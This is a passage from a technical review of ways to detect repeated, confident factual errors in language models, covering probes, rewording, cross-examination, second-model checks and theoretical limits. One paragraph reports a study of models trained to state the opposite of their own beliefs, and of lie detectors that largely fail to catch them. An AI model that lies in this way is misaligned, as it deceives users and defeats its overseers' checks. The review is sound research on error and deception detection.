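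On these questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy and 0.73 for the best of three hidden-state probes. On the full set of questions, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.794. This drop fits the explanation, because removing a misleading phrase can reveal the right answer only if the model has learned that answer.

The figures come from tests in which no scientist appeared in both the training and the test data. When Tong and colleagues split the data by question instead, the best probe's AUROC rose to 0.90 from 0.73 or 0.77 (the paper gives both), while their own detector's barely changed. Probes can evidently learn a lot about particular people, so published scores from random splits deserve suspicion.

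A set of controls on the known-fact questions shows where the 0.910 comes from:

| What the classifier uses (AUROC) | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference between the two names | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states for both names, nothing removed | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus changes after blanking out phrases | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Full detector | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
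| Full method without the alternative answer | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Disturbing the prompt improves on the undisturbed hidden states alone by less than two points for Llama and Mistral and by nine points for Qwen. It helps more on new subjects. When Tong and colleagues applied the classifiers to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without retraining them, the disturbance added 4, 14 and 20 points for the three models.

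At least for Llama, the choice of which phrase to remove matters less than expected from the theory. Removing random spans gave an AUROC of 0.89 on ScientistQA, only two points below removing targeted phrases.

Having a second candidate answer matters more. In ScientistQA, both names are already in the question, so the detector gets no extra information. On TriviaQA, where it scored 0.949 for Llama, each pair consists of the reference answer and a prepared wrong one, so the detector is always given the correct answer and only has to tell which of the two it is. The paper attributes only 11% of the TriviaQA errors to a misleading context, so the high score is probably due more to the pair than to competing associations.

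An operator checking the answer "Chicago" doesn't have "Honolulu" to compare it with. Ten identical samples don't provide an alternative either, so the operator lacks a pair to compare exactly when an agreement check has failed. Another language model could propose the alternative, as in Tong and colleagues' work on two other benchmarks.

An open-ended version of the method needs no alternative answer. It measures only how much the average log-probability of the given answer changes when a phrase is blanked out. On known-fact ScientistQA questions, its AUROCs of 0.87, 0.74 and 0.76 convert to recovery rates of roughly 61%, 35% and 39% at a 10% false-alarm rate. It did better on TriviaQA, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94. But neither test set was limited to repeated errors. In a separate check on the known-fact questions, 57% of Llama's errors were on questions it got wrong in at least five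 of six samples even though it clearly had the facts, but there is no separate AUROC for that group.

Short questions contain little that can be removed. "Where was Barack Obama born?" contains almost nothing except his name and the relation being asked about. If the name itself leads the model to answer "Chicago", the method can't remove it without losing the question. The method is better suited to an overriding error, for example when a student's chatty prompt mentions Obama's years as a community organizer and that detail leads the model to answer "Chicago".

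The full scan needs about 74 altered prompts per question and takes 2.7 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU. Using the model's attention to choose which spans to test cuts the time to 1.7 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Both versions need access to the model's token probabilities and hidden states. For closed commercial models, Tong and colleagues propose sending the question with and without a targeted phrase, along with random edits of the same length, and comparing the answers. They haven't tested this method.

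## Asking follow-up questions and consulting a second model

Most of the checks so far need access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a model another question. Resampling the original question may only produce "Chicago" again, whereas the answer to a new question may contradict "Chicago", which would mean that at least one of the two answers is false.

Better ways of comparing the samples with each other seem unlikely to catch many more errors. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the pairwise comparisons between ten samples to estimate how well any formula could detect errors from those comparisons. The best existing agreement scores already came close to that estimate.

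### Testing the Chicago answer

Suppose a model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A checker then asks which state Obama was born in and which US president's birth appears in Honolulu's records. The checker asks each question in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the replies.

| First answer | State of birth | President in Honolulu's birth records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
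| Chicago | Hawaii | Obama | Error exposed by both replies |
| Chicago | Illinois | Obama | Error exposed by the records question |
| Chicago | Illinois | None | Error missed |
| Honolulu | Illinois | Obama | False alarm |

The state question is the weaker test. Obama was a senator for Illinois, so the association that leads to "Chicago" may also lead to "Illinois". The records question starts from Honolulu instead of Obama, so it is more likely to draw on other associations.

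In the third row, the false answers are consistent with each other. If the model's other answers about Obama are consistent with them too, further questions won't produce a contradiction. In the last row, the birthplace is correct, but a mistake about the state counts against it because a contradiction doesn't show which of the two answers is false.

### Rewording the question

The simplest new question is the old one in other words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, turned this into a detector with three steps:

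1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a second prompt removes any that changed the meaning.
2. The model under test answers each one.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair.

The score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original:

$$Z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C\big((x_0, s_0),\,(x_j, s_j)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ and $s_0$ are the original question and answer, $x_j$ and $s_j$ are a rewording and its answer, and $C$ is 0 if the two pairs mean the same thing and 1 if they don't. The comparison has to include the questions, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

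In one example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime, usually giving 7 and 13 as divisors. When the question was worded in three other ways, it correctly answered each time that the number is prime.

On a set of questions about whether a number is prime, rewording reached an AUROC of 0.99 and resampling 0.66. This result deserves little weight because every number in the set is prime and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A model that answered "yes, it's prime" to every rewording would score perfectly even if it couldn't recognize a prime.

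The tests on GPT-3.5's own answers are more informative. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. By the bell-curve conversion, the share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rises from 36% to 49% on HotpotQA and from 30% to 41% on Natural Questions. These figures include errors that resampling already finds, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

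Rewording can catch an overriding error but, by definition, not a held false belief. How often each case occurs among repeated errors is poorly measured. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which studies consistency under changed inputs, points out that earlier work did not measure what fraction of all errors pass such a check.

### Verification questions answered without the draft

For longer answers, a model can check its own claims one at a time. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, list questions that would test its claims, answer them, and then revise the draft. The goal was to correct the text, but the question and answer steps can also be used to detect errors.

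The model should answer the verification questions without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. On similar list questions, about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

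This gain depends on asking a verification question that differs from the original. If a model includes Obama in a list of politicians born in Chicago, asking where he was born is a new test. But if the user asked "Where was Barack Obama born?", the natural verification question is the same, and answering it without the draft amounts to drawing another sample. Catching a confident error in a short answer requires asking about something the answer implies, such as the state where he was born.

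Revision also removes correct claims. On the list questions, the average number of false names per question fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. If removing a name counts as flagging it as false, the method caught 77% of the false names and wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones. These are net changes, since a revised list can contain new names. Dropping over a third of the correct names is a substantial loss, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. The 36% figure is imprecise because there were only 56 questions, on which the total number of correct names fell from about 33 to 21.

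Short biographies lost a much smaller share of their correct facts. The best version, which added a separate prompt to compare each verification answer with the draft, raised the share of supported facts from 56% to 71%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By these figures, it removed about half of the false facts and only about 5% of the correct ones.

None of this supplies knowledge that the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that verification without outside data may confirm a wrong answer.

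### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model cross-examines the model that made a claim. The examiner writes questions to test the claim, and the other model answers them. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before judging the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can play both parts under different prompts.

For example, when a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, the examiner asked who the god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The model answered that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess, and the examiner rejected the claim.

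Cohen and colleagues report precision $P$, the share of rejected claims that were wrong, and recall $R$, the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. They also give the share of all claims that were wrong, $e$, so we can calculate the false-alarm rate:

$$F = \frac{R\,e\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-e)}$$

The table covers ChatGPT and GPT-3. Each model examined its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least twice. LAMA consists of simple factual statements to complete, and PopQA contains questions about subjects such as films and their screenwriters.

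| Questions | ChatGPT, errors caught | ChatGPT, false alarms | GPT-3, errors caught | GPT-3, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 76% | 3% | 78% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 4% | 72% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 76% | 14% | 77% | 20% |
| PopQA | 84% | 15% | 71% | 20% |

Asking ChatGPT only whether it was sure caught 18% to 29% of errors on the first three sets, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. Asking specific questions caught many errors that this general question missed.

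The table doesn't show how many of these errors the model would have repeated under resampling. Cohen and colleagues' reading of 96 examinations suggests that repeated errors are harder for the examiner to catch. The examined model had given at least one false supporting answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, and in about half of those where the examiner caught the error. For example, a model that claimed an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) gave the same number when the examiner asked how many there are. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have learned a large set of false facts that are consistent with each other.

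They also tested claims that the models made up on request. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these, compared with 76% to 84% of its own errors. A model asked for a false answer may well have the right one available, so errors made on request are probably easier to detect than genuine ones.

The contribution of the follow-up rounds is less clear. The paper reports that removing them cut GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups ran only once, nearly all of the drop comes from the missing vote.

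### When questioning overturns a correct answer

Each extra follow-up question adds another chance of rejecting a correct answer. Suppose each follow-up has a 2% chance of producing a reply that contradicts a correct answer. If these errors are independent and one contradiction is enough to reject the answer, asking seven questions would reject about 13% of correct answers.

A leading question makes this worse. If a model has correctly answered "Honolulu", the checker asks "Wasn't he actually born in Chicago?", and the model changes its answer, the result is a false alarm. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to agree with a fact stated in a yes/no question whether or not it is true, so a question that repeats a false claim from the draft can also hide the error. Open questions avoid both problems. In a test on Wikipedia categories, they gave a precision of 0.22, compared with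 0.19 for yes/no questions.

The examiner's instructions may also affect how often it raises false alarms. Cohen and colleagues told the GPT-3 examiner to prove the claim wrong, but asked the ChatGPT examiner to verify it. GPT-3 had more false alarms on every question set. The two models differ in other ways, so the prompt wording is only one possible reason.

Some methods prompt a model to sound unsure. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) prompts a model for answers phrased as uncertain or as certain, and measures the change. In one example, the question was what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, and the reference answer was Rachel, Nevada. The model gave that answer under the normal prompt but suggested Las Vegas when it had to sound unsure. A plain comparison of the two replies would flag the first one. The paper's own score didn't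 flag it; the score was −6.7 for this answer and between 6.4 and 8.1 for four false answers. One example can't establish a false-alarm rate, but it shows that a changed reply is weak evidence of an error when the prompt itself calls for doubt.

Even a change that preserves a question's meaning can make a model's correct answer wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shuffled the answer options in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29. If both figures cover the same questions, at least two in five correct answers became wrong. Shuffling would expose some answers that depended on an option's position, but a detector that flagged every changed answer would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

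### Asking a different model

A second model may have learned different associations, so it can contradict an answer that the first model gives under every wording. The simplest check is to ask both models the same question and flag any difference in their answers. Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-3.5 with Guanaco-33B, an open model, and also asked the reworded questions. Compared with rewording alone, this raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 on Natural Questions. On a set of questions about US senators, the second models declined to answer so often that the check missed most of the planted errors.

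Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid generating a second answer. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable it finds each token:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v\big(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}\big)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $\hat{y}$, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each token. When Llama-3-8B dated the US entry into the Second World War to 1942 instead of 1941, Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, so the score was high.

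On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On TriviaQA without supporting text, which is closer to the Chicago question, it averaged 0.75, slightly below the first model's entropy at 0.78. These results cover all errors, not just repeated ones. Gorbett and Jana describe cases where only the first model is wrong as confident errors, but they don't select them by confidence, so the benefit for repeated errors is unknown.

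Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked far worse, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and TriviaQA. Its probabilities evidently contained information that its yes/no judgment did not.

Tan and colleagues tested repeated errors separately. They gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model. Averaged over four models and two question sets, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained on one question set and tested on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. By the bell-curve conversion, the share of repeated errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rises from 48% to 61% in the first case and from 37% to 52% in the second.

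In one comparison on the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model's own states scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874. Together they scored 0.879, only slightly better than the Llama probe alone. The Llama probe needs only the text of the answer, so an operator could use an open model to check a closed one. Training it still requires a labeled collection of the closed model's repeated errors.

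### Errors that models share

A second model can't expose an error that it makes too. Let $q$ be the share of the first model's missed errors on which the second model is also wrong, and $s$ the share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer. A check that flags any difference between the two answers then has

$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - q\,s$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured $s$ on two large collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies. Choosing a strong second model from another company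 therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, an agreement check leaves 120 wrong and 630 right answers unflagged. If the second model also fails on half of the 120 and $s$ is 60%, the two models give the same wrong answer in 36 cases, and comparing them catches the other 84, or 70%. If $s$ were at the random rate of 33%, the comparison would catch 100. It also raises a false alarm when the second model gets a question wrong that the first got right. If this happens on 15% of the 630 right answers, the operator gets about 95 false alarms. A stronger second model makes fewer errors, which reduces both missed errors and false alarms, but its remaining errors are more likely to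 match the first model's.

Tan and colleagues found far less overlap on open questions. Only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated were also repeated errors for Llama-3.1-70B. This figure estimates $q\,s$ as a whole, so it doesn't conflict with a high $s$. It is probably somewhat low for a single comparison, because it counts only errors that Llama gives every time. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than a test with three wrong options.

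Newer evidence on harder questions is less encouraging. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small exploratory test, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also reports that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent across samples, so more of them would get past an agreement check and reach the second model.

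Gorbett and Jana report an extreme example of how gaps shared by two models can weaken a cross-model score. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with supporting text, the two models' accuracies differed by only one percentage point. The cross-model score had an AUROC of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy.

### The number of calls, and which answers to check

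The costs below are estimates for one short answer, counting each request to a model as a call.

| Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Ten rewordings | 31 calls |
| Three rewordings | 10 calls |
| One cross-examination | 14 calls |
| Three cross-examinations with a majority vote | 40 calls |
| One answer from a second model, plus a comparison | 2 calls |
| A second model's surprise at the answer | 1 pass, with no text generated |

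The estimate for rewording includes one call to write the new questions, then one per question to check its meaning, answer it and compare the result. Zhang and colleagues found that two to four rewordings were enough for reasonably good performance. Cross-examinations averaged about seven questions, and the examiner's prompts roughly double the number of calls.

Calls to a large model also take more computation than calls to a small one. Xue and colleagues estimate that the second model adds $pN_v/N_t$ times the computation of the agreement check, where $p$ is the share of questions sent to the second model, and $N_v$ and $N_t$ are the sizes of the second and first models. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to check every answer from a 7-billion-parameter one therefore adds ten times the computation of the agreement check.

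Xue and colleagues save money by consulting the second model only when agreement is intermediate. Their procedure flags answers with very low agreement and accepts those with very high agreement. This makes sense for average performance, but if unanimous answers fall in the accepted range, the second model never checks them and so can't catch the errors that the first model repeats every time.

An operator looking for repeated errors should instead flag the answers whose samples disagree and send all the others to the second model. In the example of 1,000 answers, the agreement check flags 250 and the second model checks the remaining 750. This avoids only a quarter of the calls to the second model, but the second model checks every error that the agreement check missed.

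## What a model can and cannot reveal about a false belief it holds

Rewording a question can't expose a false belief the model holds, and follow-up questions can't either if the model's related answers are all consistent with that belief. A probe on the model's hidden states might still find the error, but only if those states differ between false and correct answers, which training doesn't guarantee.

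### Why a falsehood may leave no trace

Two worlds could have the same training data, in which every document gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, even though he was born there in only one of them. If a developer in each world trains a model with the same procedure and random seed, the two models are identical, including their hidden states and their replies to every follow-up question. A check that examines only the model has to return the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

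Real training data is rarely so one-sided, and an operator has to judge many answers at once. For that case, the argument runs as follows:

1. A detector computes a score from the model's state.
2. If correct and false answers produce the same states equally often, they also produce the same scores equally often.
3. A model learns a falsehood from text by the same procedure as it learns a fact, so the two may lead to the same kinds of state.
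4. On such falsehoods, the detector does no better than chance.

Step 2 holds mathematically for any kind of input. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, includes a short proof. Computing a score can discard differences between two groups but can't create them, so if the groups are identical, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Step 3 is the weak step because it is only a claim about what may happen.

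### How much difference a detector needs

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two groups of states are. Take any set of states, and find the share of false answers and the share of correct answers whose states fall in it. TV is the largest gap between these two shares that any set can give. In the notation of *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026),

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

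where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $A$ is a set of states. Since a detector with a fixed threshold flags one such set, its recovery rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest recovery rate this allows at each false-alarm rate, and taking the area underneath, gives a limit on the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

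*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved this for detectors of machine-written text, but the proof holds for any two distributions. The limit is 0.5 when TV = 0 and 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 when TV = 0.2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recovery at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 60% |

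In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, an agreement check left 120 errors undetected. If the total variation distance (TV) were 0.2, any second detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% could catch at most 36 of those errors.

The best detector may fall short of this limit. Suppose 20% of false answers have states that never occur with correct answers, and the other 80% have the same distribution of states as correct answers. TV is then 0.2, but the best AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. A detector can reach the limit of 0.68 only if 20% of correct answers also have states that never occur with false ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, which is true only in special cases like the second one here.

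TV between whole hidden states can overstate how well a probe could detect errors. A state usually encodes both the question and the answer, so a detector with its own encyclopedia could in principle read "Obama" and "Chicago" from the state and look them up. TV would then be close to 1, but only because the encyclopedia supplies the truth. For a probe without an encyclopedia, the relevant TV is measured only on features it can use on questions it hasn't seen.

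A few hundred examples are too few to measure the TV distance directly, but a probe's AUROC gives a lower bound on it. Cheang and colleagues found the states behind associated errors scattered among those behind correct answers, and their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69. By the inequality, TV is then at least 0.21, if the score reflects a real difference rather than how they selected the errors.

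Probe scores also put an upper bound on the share of repeated errors that are completely hidden. If a share $u$ of these errors has states exactly like those of correct answers, a probe's AUROC is 0.5 on that share and at most 1 on the rest, so its overall AUROC is at most $1 - u/2$. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a probe on the model's own states averaged 0.81 on repeated errors, which puts $u$ at no more than 38%. On an unfamiliar question set, the probe averaged 0.75, which raises the limit to 50%. Most repeated errors therefore seem to leave some trace, but the figures also allow for a large group that leaves none.

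Collecting more states helps only if each one carries some information. When the total variation distance is $\delta$ per sample, reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples, according to the summary of earlier work in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. That is a few dozen at $\delta = 0.2$, but no number is enough at $\delta = 0$. Thirty rewordings of the question about Obama aren't independent samples, because they all draw on the same learned link.

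### How a false belief can still differ

Follow-up questions can expose a false belief if it conflicts with the model's other beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, reports that larger models' stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often. If larger models recall related facts more reliably, an isolated false belief should be easier to find, but they may also have learned falsehoods that agree with each other, which would be harder to find. The checks measure only consistency, so they can't show which effect is larger.

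A false belief may also have weaker support in training than a fact does, and Liew and colleagues' gradient score is based on that assumption. Popular misconceptions are probably an exception.

The last possibility is that the model has stored the correct answer alongside the false one. If it never produces the correct answer, the rewording test that Kim and colleagues use can't distinguish this error from one where the model hasn't stored the correct answer.

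### Correct answers that never come out

*Inside-Out* tests for such hidden knowledge by comparing candidate answers to the same question. For each question, it defines knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

The researchers computed $K$ with four scores. Three use only the model's token probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The fourth is a linear probe on the hidden states. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than each of the other three, the model has information that its outputs don't show.

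The experiment tested chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe gave the highest $K$ in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

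For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In only about one in six of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate when the reference answer was added to the list. The 56% also includes questions on which the model guessed differently each time, so it is unknown how often the probe would rank the correct answer first when the model holds a false belief.

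One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma usually answers "BMW":

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

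The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so $K$ is 1. Ranking the answers by probability gives a $K$ of only 3/8. But a detector has to use the same threshold for every question, and a threshold of 0.1 would flag "Volvo" along with "BMW". A perfect ranking within each question therefore doesn't guarantee a good AUROC across questions.

The ranking also helps only if the candidates include a correct answer. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, only slightly above the 21.2% for the model's default answers. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. As with Tong and colleagues' method, an operator would need another source for that answer.

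### What a truth probe measures

A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by adding negation. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. A probe on the last layer was 83% accurate on new statements about scientific facts, but 41% accurate, which is below chance, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

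A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so this one responded to negation, but badly. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%, and the best of the three layers tested reached 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly different datasets.

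If a truth probe tracks how often a claim appears in text, for instance, it will give a popular misconception a high truth score. It could then detect most invented falsehoods and still miss every widespread one.

Later work on probes partly answers this objection. *Inside-Out* describes two ways in which training data can mislead a probe. Invented false answers are often improbable, so the probe may learn to detect low probability. If the training data consists of the model's own right and wrong answers to different questions, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. *Inside-Out* avoids both problems by using questions that the model answers correctly by default and pairing each correct answer with a wrong answer sampled from the model for the same question. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, the probe can't distinguish them by whether the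 model knows the subject.

The correct answer in each pair is likely to be the more probable one. But the probe must detect more than low probability. In 7.2% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1% and never produced it in 1,000 samples.

The probe's result might still depend on how the answers are worded. Every correct answer used in training matched the reference database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd text. The reference answers added at test time also had the database's wording. One could measure how much of the result comes from wording by adding a wrong name from the same database and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

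*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate, be coherent (a statement and its negation shouldn't both count as true), work uniformly across subjects, and be something the model uses to produce its output. These are sensible standards for reading a model's beliefs, but a probe that met them wouldn't show which of those beliefs are false. If a model treats "Obama was born in Chicago" as true, a probe that reads its beliefs accurately will mark the statement as true.

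Lie detectors have the same limit, because they look for a mismatch between what a model states and what it believes. They don't yet detect even that mismatch reliably. Cooney (2026) tested four detectors in *Did you lie?* on 13 models trained to state the opposite of beliefs that Cooney had verified in their written reasoning. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favored beliefs that appear in such reasoning.

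### What the formal results assume

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when a detector can determine whether everything a model produces is true. In its setup, the true statements form an unknown set $K$, which is one of a known list of candidate sets. The detector sees true statements one after another and can check whether the model produces any given statement. After finitely many steps, it must settle on the right verdict about whether everything the model produces is in $K$. The paper proves that this is possible exactly when the detector could also identify which candidate set is $K$. Earlier work had shown that identifying $K$ is impossible for most collections of candidate sets.

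Suppose, for example, that the statements are whole numbers, and that the true ones are either all of them or only those from 1 to some unknown $n$. The model produces every whole number. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the detector can't tell whether 1,001 is false or just hasn't come up yet. If the list never ends, the detector may keep changing its verdict.

(The paper gives a different example, in which each candidate set contains all multiples of some number, and claims that detection is impossible there. That seems to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on the right number, which identifies the set. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

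Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually sees every possible statement correctly labelled true or false. The proof uses a detector that reports hallucination as soon as the model produces a statement labelled false. This detector only looks statements up in a list, so the theorem doesn't show that a detector can learn from some labelled errors to recognize others.

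Neither theorem covers a probe, because the detector in this setup checks only which statements the model produces and never sees its hidden states. The detector also judges the model's whole output. A single false statement anywhere means the model counts as hallucinating, and the detector doesn't have to decide whether a particular answer is false. The setup has no prompts and no time limit. Karbasi and colleagues call labelled errors "fundamentally necessary", but they prove only that true examples alone are usually insufficient in this setting. They leave open how many labels a detector needs, whether it can work when some labels are wrong, and whether other kinds of feedback would work.

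Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked how many errors to expect from a model whose training data contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that has to tell valid responses from wrong ones. Half of its test cases are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible wrong responses chosen at random. If each question has $|V|$ valid and $|E|$ wrong responses, the classifier accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's own error rate then satisfies

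$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate. The calibration term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted responses. It should be small after the initial training on text, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the data better.

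A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, the model gives wrong dates at least 38% of the time. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

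The theorem doesn't show that these errors repeat across samples. Many of them should be guesses, which an agreement check can catch. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. But even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors, since 5% of the answers it gives with 95% probability are false.

The inequality shows that a model that can't tell valid responses from errors will produce errors. It doesn't show the reverse, so a model that produces errors may still contain information that separates them from facts. The classifier in the inequality uses only the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't limit what a probe of the model's internal activations could detect. It also doesn't make errors inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer from a fixed database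 and otherwise say "I don't know".

The theorem's most important assumption for held false beliefs is that the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy falsehoods from training text, but they don't treat this formally. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth, so a statement counts as a fact if the source documents can contain it. If those documents give Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a model that repeats the claim hasn't hallucinated by that definition.

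### What labels can add

Labels supply information the model lacks. The models in the two imagined worlds are identical, but a person who checks Obama's birth certificate would label "Chicago" false in one world and true in the other. Each label settles only one claim, and a probe trained on such labels can find other errors only if the model's hidden states for those errors have something in common with its hidden states for the labelled ones.

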